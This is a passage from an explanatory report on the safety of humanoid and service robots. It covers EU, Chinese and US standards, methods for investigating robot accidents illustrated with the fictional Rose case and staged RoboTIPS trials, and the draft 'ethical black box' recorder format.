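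The regulation exempts equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks. A general-purpose humanoid would probably not qualify just because a park had rented it. A company that changes a robot in a way the manufacturer did not foresee can take on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard that requires new protection. An integrator that teaches a reception robot to kick could easily fall under this rule.

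ISO 13482 could eventually help manufacturers show that they comply. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists the replacement edition as related to both the old directive and the new regulation. But manufacturers who follow the standard are presumed to comply only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers products that consumers are likely to use and requires attention to vulnerable users such as children. A robot dog that a shop lets children steer fits this description well. The mall humanoid is a harder case because the audience watches it without using it.

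Both regulations mainly concern the product. The manufacturer may have to state a safe distance in the manual, but whether anyone puts up a fence at that distance depends on the mall, the rental company and national law.

### China's standards

China has more standards for humanoids than anywhere else, but nearly all are voluntary. People's Daily mentions two national safety standards already in force, one with general principles for all robots and one for service robots in homes and similar places. Both are recommended standards, so a manufacturer can normally sell a robot without following them. However, China's Product Quality Law forbids products that pose an unreasonable danger to people.

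In October 2026, regulators approved the first six national standards specifically for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover the general framework, perception, decisions, movement, handling and testing in simulation. According to RFID世界网, a trade site, these are also recommended standards.

*从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (Beijing Daily [北京日报], 2026) calls the recommended top speed near people, 0.5 metres per second, a safety red line. That is about half an adult's strolling pace. The limit could have softened a collision like the one in Chengdu, where a humanoid walked into a spectator. It would do little about kicks, because a robot standing still can swing its foot much faster than that.

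Most of the other figures that Beijing Daily reports concern whether a robot can do useful work, and a humanoid could meet all of these targets and still kick a child. The robot should be able to walk at 1 metre per second or faster on level ground and, with one arm, pick up rigid objects at least 90% of the time and fragile or easily deformed ones 85% of the time. It must also update its information about its joints and posture at least 200 times a second, which helps with safety because a robot that senses its posture too slowly cannot correct its balance.

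On 16 November, the industry ministry issued five more standards on the evaluation of intelligence, key parts and training, according to the financial site 中金在线. The ministry's August draft guide also covers grades of capability and rules for identity codes. Xinhua's summary of the guide singles out only industry for detailed performance requirements, not public places such as malls, where children are far more likely to be.

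### Tracing a robot

China is also trying to make each robot traceable. *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (Economic Information Daily [经济参考报], 2026) describes a new standard under which every humanoid should keep one identity number from manufacture to scrapping. Yu Xiumin, deputy head of the institute that works on China's electronics standards, said that after an accident the parties can easily shift responsibility to one another, and there are no records to trace what happened.

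Since 1 May 2026, a local regulation in Hangzhou, where Unitree has its headquarters, has encouraged companies to assign codes to robots made, sold or used in the city and to record their production, sale, maintenance and disposal. Taking part is voluntary, according to People's Daily. The companies with the worst maintenance records therefore have the least reason to do so.

### The United States

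No American federal agency has to approve a humanoid robot before it performs in a mall. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of dangerous consumer products, usually after they have gone on sale. OSHA's rules protect workers, such as the employee holding the controller, but not the children in the audience.

The closest American standard is UL 3300, which explicitly covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, including those that perform. A manufacturer can pay a testing laboratory to certify a model to this standard, but federal law does not generally require it. The mall or its insurer could ask for a certificate. They should also ask which version of the robot the laboratory tested, because a certificate for a robot that walks and waves is little evidence that the same robot is safe after an integrator has added kicks.

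American factory standards cover more of a robot's daily use. In September 2026, an industry association published a standard on what companies must do to operate industrial mobile robots safely, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). A mall would benefit from something similar, since it makes many of the same decisions about routes, staff and training but has less experience with robots.

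### Do humanoids need their own standards?

The IEEE humanoid study group thinks existing standards leave serious gaps in three main areas: classifying humanoids, testing their stability, and guiding their physical and psychological interaction with people. In the group's 2025 report, Prather and Keller explain that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. The report calls for an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys humanoids around the public or untrained people, but malls in China have already deployed them without one.

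The group proposed that the standards body ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on measures of performance, and ISO on safety thresholds. Prather works for ASTM, so he has an interest in the case for more standards. But others have reached similar conclusions, including Sárosi, who found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

None of this necessarily calls for standards that apply only to humanoids. A robot's weight, speed and balance determine how hard it can hit or fall on someone, and having a head and two arms makes little difference. A four-legged robot can also lose its balance, and a heavy arm on wheels can hit as hard as a humanoid's. Manufacturers could also evade a rule based on shape by changing a robot's shape without making it less dangerous.

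The study group largely accepts this argument. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather recommends classifying robots by their physical abilities, behaviour, use and risk instead of their appearance. ISO's group on balancing robots deliberately avoided the word "humanoid", according to Robot Today. ISO has also begun a general standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, for hazards common to industrial and service robots. It excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers, so it could apply to machines that neither standard covers. It was still a working draft in April 2026.

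A robot's appearance affects how people behave around it. A child may run up to hug a robot with a face but keep away from a bare metal arm, and an elderly person may expect a humanlike machine to understand more than it does. It therefore makes sense to set limits on force and falling according to what the machine can do, and to add requirements for robots whose appearance encourages trust.

Approaches also differ on whether to assess the robot or its use. Robot Today contrasts China's plan to grade a robot's intelligence on five levels with the American approach of assessing a particular task in a particular workspace. The Chinese grade would stay with the robot wherever it goes. For the mall, the American approach is better, because the manager could not learn from a high intelligence grade how far the robot can kick or where the children will stand. The disadvantage of the American approach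 is cost, since each venue needs a new assessment and a small rental company may work at a different mall every weekend.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that even a good assessment of the machine misses part of the problem. He points out that a robot changes what a person does, which in turn changes what the robot senses and does next. For example, a robot might release a mug of tea when it senses a pull. This could work every time with healthy adults but fail with someone whose hand trembles, because the tremor registers as a pull before the person has a firm grip.

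Lee objects that the revision of ISO 13482 recognises such hazards but lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for them. The point about tests is strong, because without an agreed test, two manufacturers can both say they have considered people with tremors when only one has tried its robot with any. The point about enforcement is weaker, because standards bodies cannot punish anyone, so governments would have to provide it.

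He also objects that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups writing the standard. These groups have to decide whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable, which are partly value judgements. Manufacturers, by contrast, are often well represented. SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) shows that four of the five deputy chairs of China's committee work for robotics companies, including Unitree and AgiBot. These companies know the machines better than almost anyone, but they also have to pay for any safety feature the committee recommends.

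For robot shows, the most useful proposal may be to regulate the venues. Zhang Li, a law professor in Chongqing, told People's Daily that humanoids should have to meet entry conditions and pass a safety assessment before entering malls, schools, tourist sites and care homes. The assessment could set the distance between the robot and the fence, which should account for how far the robot travels before it stops and how far it reaches when it kicks or falls.

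## How is a robot accident investigated?

A safety investigator asks what happened, why it happened, and what has to change so that it doesn't happen again. Investigators in aviation and health care have long worked this way, and in 2020 Winfield and colleagues proposed the same approach for social-robot accidents. In Xiangyang, the girl's mother could use the museum's recordings to describe fairly well what happened, but the public still has no full explanation of why it happened or what the museum changed afterwards.

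Safety investigators aim to prevent a repeat of the accident, so a good explanation should help them find a remedy. "The controller misjudged the distance" may be true, but the only remedy it suggests is telling him to be more careful. It is more useful to say that the museum relied on one man to judge the distance by eye, which suggests putting up a fence. Investigators usually leave blame and compensation to others.

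### Holes in the defences

Investigators often explain accidents using the Swiss cheese model, which is based on the work of the psychologist James Reason. Each slice represents a defence, such as a backup part, an alarm, staff training, a manager's decision or a regulator's rule. Every slice has holes, because no defence works every time. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

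At a humanoid show, the safeguards might be a software limit on kicks, a trained controller, an attendant who keeps children back, and a fence. A child gets hurt only if all four fail. The investigator asks why each one failed, including those nobody at the show was thinking about when the robot kicked.

One decision can make holes in several slices, as when a rental firm that is short of money cuts spending on training, the attendant and the fence. The model can therefore mislead people into thinking that the holes line up by bad luck. The earlier calculation, in which three precautions together prevented 992 of 1,000 accidents, depended on the precautions failing independently, and an investigator has to check whether they did.

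### The team and its work

Winfield and colleagues divide an investigation into four stages: gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions and, if necessary, applying remedies. Investigators can complete the first three themselves, but applying remedies usually depends on a manufacturer or operator, which may not want to pay for them.

One proposal is for a team of five, led by an experienced accident investigator. The other members are an expert on how people and robots interact, an expert on robot hardware and software, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The investigator and the two experts should be independent. A case involving a child might also need a child psychologist, and one in a hospital might need a senior health-care specialist.

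The manager and the engineer know things that the other members need, and the manufacturer may be the only one able to interpret the robot's data. But these two also have the most to lose from the findings, so it might be safer to question them as witnesses and let the three independent members draw the conclusions.

### Why-because analysis

For analysing the facts, Winfield and colleagues chose why-because analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and others developed for complex systems of people and machines. It produces a graph in which arrows connect causes to their effects. The team works roughly as follows:

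1. Collect the witnesses' accounts, the robot's data, any physical evidence, and information about the place.
2. Decide which facts the evidence supports, and list them with what they led to. Include "unevents", which are things that should have happened but did not.
3. Agree on the top node of the graph, which is the accident itself. There may be more than one.
4. Work downwards from the top node, adding the direct causes of each event, then the causes of those causes.
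5. Test each link by asking whether the effect would still have happened without the cause. If it would, reconsider the link.

The team may have to repeat these steps several times. If necessary, it can also use a formal proof to check that the finished graph is correct.

Unevents are easy to miss because no camera records them. Identifying them also requires a judgement about what should have happened. In the Xiangyang case, "The museum did not put up a fence" belongs on the list only because a reasonable museum would have considered one. Nobody would list the fact that the robot did not sing. A team therefore cannot keep its own standards of good practice entirely out of the graph.

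### Rose's fall

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with the case of the elderly woman whose assistance robot did not call for help, whom they call Rose. She lives in a flat in a retirement complex. Sensors in the flat track her movements and communicate with the robot through a central box, the home hub. Her neighbour Barbara finds her on the kitchen floor.

Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high cupboard and slipping, but nothing afterwards. She was not wearing her alarm bracelet. Based on her condition, the paramedics think she was too weak for the robot to hear her from more than two metres away. Barbara, who was in shock, does not recall seeing the robot. One paramedic saw it moving "aimlessly" between the living area and the kitchen.

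The team also talks to people who were not there when Rose fell. Her doctor reports that she had become more forgetful. Michelle, the complex's cleaner, had spent an hour in the flat that day and noticed nothing unusual. She finished her normal routine by wiping the door handles, and then the whole robot, with disinfectant. A less thorough team might not have interviewed Michelle, and would then probably never have learned that the disinfectant had damaged the robot's sensors.

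The robot's data cover the previous 24 hours. The connection to the hub had failed on and off, including when Rose fell, and the camera and other navigation sensors seemed to be producing errors. The robot had not registered a fall, but it had asked aloud several times for help with its connection. Rose probably did not understand these requests.

The team gives the graph two top nodes, Rose's fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. The causes of the fall form a short chain: she wanted something from a high cupboard, climbed on a chair and slipped. The failed alarm has much more complicated causes. The missing bracelet belongs under the alarm rather than the fall, because Rose would have fallen even if she had been wearing it.

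### Four ways to raise the alarm

The robot could have detected the fall in four ways, and all of them failed. The table applies the test from step 5 to each failure by repairing it and leaving everything else unchanged.

| How the robot could have learned of the fall | Why it did not | If only this had worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rose calls out to it | It was too far away to hear her | It hears her but cannot send an alarm |
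| Its own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them | It detects the fall but cannot send an alarm |
| Rose uses her bracelet | She had forgotten to put it on | The signal goes through the hub and never reaches the robot |
| The flat's sensors report the fall through the hub | The connection was down | It probably receives the report and sends an alarm |

Only the connection passes the test. Taken literally, the test implies that neither the disinfectant nor the forgotten bracelet caused the failure, because even without them the robot could not have called anyone. This problem arises whenever two failures are each enough to produce the same result.

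Porter and colleagues' definition of a cause, as a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions, handles the case better. The robot could not report a fall it had not detected, so the failure of every means of detection was sufficient by itself to prevent a report, and the damaged sensors were a necessary part of that set. Anyone trying to prevent the next accident should keep both this set and the one involving the failed connection on the graph, because the connection might work next time while the sensors are still damaged.

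The hub is nevertheless the most urgent problem. Suppose that each of the four means of detection fails in one fall out of five, independently of the others. All four would fail in only 16 falls out of 10,000. But if the hub is down 5% of the time and nothing works without it, about 515 falls out of 10,000 would go unreported. Halving the microphones' failure rate would reduce this only to about 508. Adding a backup connection that also failed 5% of the time, independently of the hub, would reduce it to about 41.

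The team's recommendations follow much the same order:

1. Give the robot a backup connection, for example through the mobile phone network.
2. Have the robot report a lost connection to a maintenance engineer, not to Rose.
3. Let the hub make emergency calls by landline, so that the bracelet works without the robot.
4. Make the robot's microphones more sensitive.
5. Have the robot remind Rose every day to put on her bracelet.
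6. Tell the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot.

The last recommendation is the weakest because it gives the instruction to the cleaner, who can do least about the problem. Michelle was following the complex's rules on infection control, which matter in a building full of elderly people. If she stops disinfecting the robot, it may spread infections, but if she continues, it may miss the next fall. The manufacturer could instead fit sensors that withstand disinfectant, or the manager could find a cleaning product that is safer for the sensors.

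None of the six would have prevented the fall itself. Moving the things Rose needs to a lower shelf would have been easy, and would have helped whatever condition her robot was in. Investigators called in because of a robot may easily spend all their effort on it and miss simple changes like this.

The team also concludes that the robot did not cause the fall. That is probably right, but the evidence is mostly Rose's memory of slipping, since the robot's navigation data were unreliable at the time. In an earlier version of the story, in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020), doctors find bruises on Rose's legs that fit a collision with the robot. Investigators would then have to find out whether the robot had knocked the chair or bumped into her after she fell. If it had knocked the chair, the robot would appear in both parts of the graph.

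The graph of a real accident is usually incomplete. For Xiangyang, the top node would be the robot's foot hitting the girl's mouth, and its two direct causes would be that the leg swung and that she was standing within reach. The causes of the swing are uncertain because the public does not know what command the controller gave. It is much clearer why she was within reach, since there was no fence and adults had let the children gather around the robot. The team could recommend a fence without knowing anything about the software, but it could not tell Unitree whether the robot needed repair.

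### Rehearsing an investigation

Rose's case is fictional, and the researchers who wrote it chose what the investigators would find. To test whether real people could carry out such an investigation, they staged accidents as part of RoboTIPS, a publicly funded British project led by Marina Jirotka at Oxford that ran from March 2019 to February 2024. Engineers have long used dummies in car crash tests, but an investigation like this also needs people who can be interviewed.

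The pandemic delayed the first staged accident, so Webb, Dumitru and colleagues began with witness interviews. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (2021) describes how they interviewed 22 people by video in November 2020. Each participant played a 70-year-old neighbour who goes to collect Rose for bingo. A researcher told the story, showed drawings and asked what the participant would do. Once the story moved inside the flat, the researcher told every participant that Rose's robot had said, "Can you help? Cannot connect to Internet." The researcher then took the drawing away and, playing the manager of the complex, asked what they had seen and done.

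Several participants did not recall the robot talking or moving closer, even when the researcher asked about it directly only minutes later. They may have paid less attention than real witnesses would, because they were looking at drawings at home, with phones and other people to distract them. But a real neighbour would be frightened and might have to answer questions days later. The robot's words were one of the most useful clues in the case, and an investigator could easily fail to learn of them from a witness.

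Webb and colleagues also suspected that some participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Only two said they would simply try Rose's door, while several went home to fetch their own robot first. People who know an investigation is about a robot may likewise remember or look for whatever involves the robot.

Witnesses may also describe robots as if they were alive. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues report in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* that investigators interviewed for the project expected witnesses to say a robot was shy or behaving oddly. A pilot would be unlikely to call a flight control system "a bit aggressive". The paramedic's word "aimlessly" is a mild example. An investigator should ask him where the robot went, how fast it moved and whether it stopped, because a robot that has lost its sensors and one that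 is searching for a signal could both look aimless.

A robot that can talk might give its own explanation of the accident, but Salvini and colleagues advise investigators not to accept it without checking. An investigator can compare the explanation with the recorded sensor readings and motor commands, as one would check a human witness's account against a video.

### The care robot and the toy dog

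The researchers first staged Rose's accident on 7 April 2022, in a model flat at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, with a humanoid robot called Pepper. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes how five colleagues played the victim, the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager. All five were men, so Rose became Ross. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole plan. The two investigators arrived knowing nothing about the accident. They inspected the flat and the robot, studied its data, interviewed everyone, and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident.

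Winfield did not publish their findings in detail because the team wanted to reuse the accident with new people. The team did so on 15 July with five volunteers and two different specialists, one in accident investigation and one in robot safety. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that this group also found the right answer. The project promised a full report in an academic journal, but RoboTIPS's *publications and useful links* lists no paper devoted to this trial, so outsiders cannot check how difficult the case was or which clue solved it.

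The second full trial, in Oxford on 21 June 2023, was about psychological harm. In the scenario, a girl's attachment to a robot dog becomes addictive and stressful, partly because a computer virus has changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the researchers staged only the investigation, not the harm to the girl. The investigators used witness accounts and the dog's data to find the cause of its misbehaviour.

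Explaining the girl's attachment to the dog is much harder than finding a virus. The dog's data could show when its behaviour changed, but she may have started to depend on it weeks earlier, and other things in her life could have contributed to her stress. Why-because analysis needs a top node, and a gradual attachment has no obvious one. A team could choose a definite event, such as the first night she refused to sleep without the dog, but a different choice might lead to different causes.

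### The exoskeleton trial of February 2024

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the only detailed account of a complete trial. An exoskeleton is a robot that a person wears. This one, made by the British company Tribonix, weighs 6.2 kilograms and has motors at the elbows that help the wearer lift up to 6 kilograms. Sensors on the upper arms pick up electrical signals from the muscles, and these signals determine when the motors help.

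In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to put boxes on high shelves in a warehouse, while Mike scans the labels and supervises him. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him. Paul denies it and says Mike was trying to throw him off balance. Mike goes home. Paul's manager urges him to take a break, but Paul goes back to work without waiting for a new supervisor. The exoskeleton then stops responding, a box falls on his face, and he loses consciousness. A paramedic cannot move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff.

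Volunteers acted this out on 21 February 2024. Besides Paul and Mike, the cast included a second supervisor, a senior manager, a paramedic and an expert representing the manufacturer. The organisers told the volunteer playing Paul the whole story so that he would not be frightened, but told the others only about their own roles. The volunteers waited in a side room until the organisers needed them and then improvised, so most of them saw the accident or its aftermath for the first time, as real witnesses would. For safety, the organisers cut the exoskeleton's power when Paul was not moving a box, and paused the action to help him into position on the floor.

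Carl Macrae, an authority on accident investigation in aviation and health care, led the investigation with Jack Hughes. The two arrived later the same day, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They examined the room and the exoskeleton, interviewed all six characters, and then looked at the recorded data. An unplanned fault had kept the recorder from capturing the muscle signals.

The investigators soon realised there had been two accidents. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed him. But the investigators had little confidence in this without the muscle signals.

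They were right to be cautious, and not only because of the missing signals. The recorder took one reading a second, so if Paul had straightened his elbows and bent them again within half a second, it would have missed the movement about half the time. He could also have pushed with his shoulder and hardly moved his elbows. Even complete muscle signals might not have settled the question, because people tense their arms both when they push someone and when they try to keep their balance.

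The investigators were much more confident about the second accident. Paul had ignored his manager's advice and broken the company's rule about working unsupervised. At the moment he fell, every value in the data dropped to zero. They correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost all power, which the organisers had arranged.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros clear and unambiguous evidence of a power loss. But they later recommend that the recorder regularly confirm that the robot is on, because a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder has failed. This was a real possibility, since the recorder had already failed to capture the muscle signals that day. In the story, though, Paul says the device stopped responding, and the paramedic finds it stiff. The investigators' confidence was still reasonable because a power loss explains these observations as well as the zeros, while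 a broken recorder explains only the zeros.

They made four recommendations:

- Co-workers should always keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing the exoskeleton.
- Workers should have to obey a senior manager who tells them to stop or to wait for a supervisor.
- The manufacturer should make sure that a power failure cannot freeze the exoskeleton while it is carrying a load.
- An alarm should warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail.

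The recommendation about freezing seems the most valuable, because it would protect careful workers as well as reckless ones. The recommendation about muscle sensors came from the unplanned fault and may be aimed at the wrong part. The exoskeleton was otherwise working normally, so the sensors may have been fine and only the recording of their signals failed.

Afterwards, the investigators said that they had found the data hard to interpret and would have liked an exoskeleton expert on the team. They also thought they should have looked at the data before the interviews so that they could ask more pointed questions. But they saw a danger in starting with the data, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. Investigators could reduce that danger and still ask pointed questions by letting witnesses give their accounts freely first, then studying the data,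 and then returning to the witnesses with specific questions.

### How much the trials prove

The organisers of a staged accident know its cause, so they can check whether the investigators got it right, which nobody can do after a real accident. The trials are good evidence that a small team can use interviews and robot data to find a planted fault within a day, even when some of the data are missing.

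The three full trials are weak evidence of how often an investigation would succeed. Investigators found the main fault in each, but teams with an even chance of success would do that one time in eight. The organisers also chose faults that somebody could find. A real fault might appear only when the floor is damp and the battery is low, and it might leave no trace in the data.

The lead investigator also had ties to the project. Winkle and colleagues had planned in 2020 to keep the project's own researchers off the investigating team. But Macrae helped write that plan and the 2020 framework, and Winfield (2024) reports in *New paper* that he led the investigation in all three trials. The project's practice was not to brief investigators on the scenario, but the framework describes Rose's accident and its causes in full, so Macrae may have known much of the answer before the care-robot trial.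 That makes the trial's success weaker evidence, and nobody knows how well an ordinary safety inspector would have done.

Everybody in the trials also wanted them to succeed. Tribonix lent its exoskeleton and helped plan the event, and the expert who represented the manufacturer co-wrote the paper. After a real injury, a manufacturer may delay handing over its data, and a worker who has broken a safety rule may lie to keep his job. A warehouse exoskeleton is also quite different from a robot that performs for children.

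Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot repeat a trial exactly. The project had expected this from the start. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues predicted that a robot's data would differ even between scenarios designed to be identical. Winfield and colleagues point out that any experiment with real robots and real people has this problem. That is fair, but other researchers deal with such variation by testing more people and including a comparison group. Kahn's experiment with the robot that withheld a $20 prize, for example, had 40 participants, although no two conversations can have been the same.

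The most important missing comparison is with investigators who have no robot data. The paper describes the recorder's role as critical, but investigators might have identified the power loss from Paul's story and the stiff arm alone. To test this, researchers could film one accident and its interviews, give the same material to 40 pairs of investigators, and withhold the robot's data from half of them. If 18 of the 20 pairs with data found the fault and only 10 of the others did, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The investigators could not ask their own questions, which is a real drawback, but the researchers could also include a case with misleading data and count how many pairs it misled.

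None of this tests why-because analysis. The paper on the exoskeleton does not mention the method, and the short accounts of the other trials do not describe how the investigators organised their reasoning.

### A method that looks for missing control

The main alternative is STAMP, an accident model developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Managers, rules and software are supposed to keep a system within safe limits, which requires feedback on whether the system is staying within them. CAST is the version used to investigate accidents, and *AUDITA* (2026) describes it as deliberately blame-free.

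*Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation* explains how its researchers applied the method to a road crash. They listed the people and organisations responsible for controlling the system and arranged them in levels. They drew downward arrows for control and upward arrows for feedback, then classified what had gone wrong with each part.

In Rose's case, the manager controls the cleaning through a rule, and Michelle carries it out. Nobody tells the manager that the robot's sensors are getting worse, and the manufacturer may never hear that its customers wipe them with disinfectant. The robot reports its lost connection only to Rose, who can't do anything about it. Investigators using CAST would look for these missing messages from the start. A why-because graph could include them too, if the team kept asking for causes beyond the flat.

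The two methods also differ in how easily other people can check the result. An investigator can say with some confidence that a bracelet that depends on the hub would not have worked without it. Whether the sensors would have survived if the manufacturer had known about the disinfectant is much harder to say, because the manufacturer might not have acted on the information. The test in why-because analysis is therefore less reliable for causes within organisations, which are CAST's main concern, than for causes within machines.

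Some causes also develop too slowly to appear in an account of the day of the accident. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's observation that people and organisations tend to drift towards the limits of safe behaviour as they save effort and money. A mall might keep children three metres from a robot at its first show and one metre away by its fiftieth, because nothing has gone wrong. An investigator would have to watch videos of the earlier shows to notice the change.

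Researchers have applied Leveson's approach to robots, but mostly before any accident has happened. Adriaensen and Pintelon (2021), in *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application*, used a related method to look for hazards in a mobile robot that works alongside staff. Adriaensen (2022) tried STAMP and two other systems methods on a similar demonstration case. *A comprehensive accident investigation system for assisted driving vehicles* bases its investigation of car crashes on STAMP. There seems to be no published CAST analysis of an accident with a robot in a home, a shop or a museum.

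Researchers could also use the filmed accident to compare why-because analysis with CAST. Half the teams would use one method and half the other. Engineers who did not know which method a team had used would then judge how many of the team's recommendations would have prevented the injury, and what each would cost.

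## What should a robot record for investigators?

A robot should record what its sensors detected, what people told it to do, what commands it sent to its motors, how its joints moved and what software it was running. The best-known proposal for such a recorder is the "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. Its inventors published a draft specification in 2022, but it has serious gaps, and no robot manufacturer seems to have adopted it.

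In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed fitting robots with a recorder. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without one. They called it "ethical" because they thought it would be unethical to leave it out. Winfield exaggerated when he wrote in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) that robot accidents would be "more or less impossible" to investigate without it, since some causes, such as a missing fence, are visible without a log. But without a log, outsiders can learn little about what happened inside the robot, and have to rely on what the companies involved choose to tell them.

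### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Early ones tracked little more than navigation, control surfaces and the pilots' controls, while modern ones record more than 1,000 measurements. They typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours and overwrite anything older.

A separate recorder stores cockpit sounds, and investigators have lost evidence because it stored too little. American rules required it to keep only the last two hours. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a taxiway in San Francisco where other aircraft were waiting. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US aviation regulator, cites 14 such losses between 2003 and 2018 and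 at least 14 more investigations hampered since then. The rule raises the minimum to 25 hours for new aircraft, and the larger recorder costs at most about $5,200 more.

Cars keep much less. According to *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the original requirement was five seconds of data before a crash, at two readings a second. Research found that this often missed the critical manoeuvre. The new requirement is 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings instead of 10. Carmakers must phase it in between September 2028 and September 2031.

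A robot should record continuously, as aircraft do. A car needs to save only 20 seconds of data because a violent impact or an airbag deployment triggers the recorder to save it, but robots often have no such trigger. The humanoid that struck a child in Shaanxi continued its dance, and Rose's care robot never registered her fall.

### Why data should flow only one way

The recorder receives data from the robot and must not be able to influence what the robot does. If it could, a fault in the recorder might cause an accident, and investigators would have to check whether the recorder had changed the events it recorded.

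Winfield and colleagues also suggest using the log to help the robot answer when its user asks "Why did you just do that?" This conflicts with the rule because, as they admit in a footnote, the robot would have to read its own recorder. A separate program could answer from a copy of the log, as long as none of its output reached the software that moves the robot.

The rule doesn't prevent every kind of interference. In Winfield's 2021 design for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, the recorder requests data over WiFi and the robot replies. A recorder that sent requests too often could slow down the robot's computer. The draft also allows the recorder to run on another machine in the same network. The connection in Rose's flat failed around the time she fell, so such a recorder could have missed the data from around her fall. Putting the recorder inside the robot would be safer.

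### The draft format

A log in the 2022 draft has three kinds of record. One record describes the robot, including its name, its manufacturer and the contact details of a person responsible for it. Another describes the log, including how many records it holds and the times of the oldest and newest. The rest contain operational data. When the space for these is full, each new record replaces the oldest, so the log always covers the most recent period.

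Each piece of data has a four-letter label. The invented entries below use the draft's format to show what a humanoid might record just after receiving a command to kick.

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ebbT 15:04:20:100 | The recorder's clock showed 20.1 seconds past 15:04 |
| txtC kick | Somebody gave the command "kick" |
| decC 0031:command received | The robot chose action 31, followed by its reason |
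| actD 007:+0060.00 | The software told joint 7 to move to 60 |
| actV 007:+0041.50 | Joint 7 was actually at 41.5 |
| camF 01:00050000:… | A picture from camera 1, with its length and contents |

The two joint entries are especially useful together. A difference between them is normal while the leg is moving. If the joint stays at 41.5, a child or something else may be blocking it. If it reaches 80 when the software set a target of 60, the fault probably lies in the motor or its control. If the software set a target of 80, investigators should look at the program or the command.

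For speech, the draft has fields for both the microphone audio and the words the robot's software recognised. If the user says "don't come here" in the audio but the text reads "come here", the robot misheard. Another field records the robot's replies, so it could preserve requests for help like those Rose's robot made, even if no witness remembered them.

### How much storage does it need?

A simple robot that writes a 200-byte record ten times a second produces about 173 megabytes of records a day. Saving one 50-kilobyte picture a second adds about 4.3 gigabytes a day, or 25 times as much.

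The draft stores the pictures as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for every byte and so doubles their size, to about 8.6 gigabytes a day. A 64-gigabyte memory card would then hold about a week of pictures and readings, or two weeks if the recorder saved the pictures in their original form. The card could hold a year of readings alone, but the draft puts everything into one sequence, so new pictures push out old readings. It would be better to give each its own space.

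A humanoid needs larger records. The Pepper robot has 20 motors, and their commanded and actual positions take 640 characters in the draft's format. With the time stamps and other required fields, each record would be just over 700 bytes. A day of records would take about 600 megabytes, which is still much less than the pictures take.

The draft's default is one motor reading every two seconds, but storage is cheap enough that there is little reason to record movement so slowly. At that rate, three out of four half-second kicks would fall entirely between readings. (The recorder in the exoskeleton trial took one reading a second and had a similar weakness.) Ten readings a second would record about five positions of the leg during each kick.

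### What the draft leaves out

Apart from each record's size and time stamp, the only operational data the draft requires are the time on the robot's own clock and a checksum. Joint positions, pictures, commands and decisions are all optional, so a robot could meet the specification without recording anything about what it saw or did. The draft's own sample record omits the robot's clock time, even though that field is required.

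Some flexibility is necessary, because a robot without a camera cannot record pictures. But the draft could require data from every sensor and motor the robot has. The record describing the robot could list these parts, so that an investigator would notice if data from one was missing from the log.

The 2022 draft has no field for several facts that would be important after an accident at a robot show: the robot's position in the room, the position of a joystick, the version of the walking software, and whether a person or the software was in control. Winfield and colleagues did include the robot's position in their 2020 list of what a Pepper should record. An IEEE group told NHTSA that the group's standard for automated cars distinguishes human from machine operation.

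Manufacturers can add their own fields and decide what the numbered decisions mean. But an investigator would then need the manufacturer's explanation to read them, a need that a common format was supposed to reduce.

### Corruption and tampering

A checksum is a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a record. If the contents change by accident, the code will almost certainly no longer match. The draft's notes specify a 64-bit checksum, but the field has room for only eight hexadecimal characters of 4 bits each, or 32 bits. An overview elsewhere in the draft allows just four characters, or 16 bits.

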